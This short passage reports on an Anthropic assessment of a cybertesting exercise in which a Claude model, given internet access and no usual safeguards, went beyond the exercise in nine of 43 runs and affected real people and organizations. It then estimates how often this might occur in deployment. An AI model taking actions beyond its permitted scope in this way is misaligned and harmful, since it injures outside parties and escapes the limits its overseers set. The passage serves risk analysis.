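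Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes such a situation, a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs (21%), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. These conditions are far from normal use, but if ten of a deployment's ten million daily episodes were similar enough to produce the same rate, they would add about two attempts a day.
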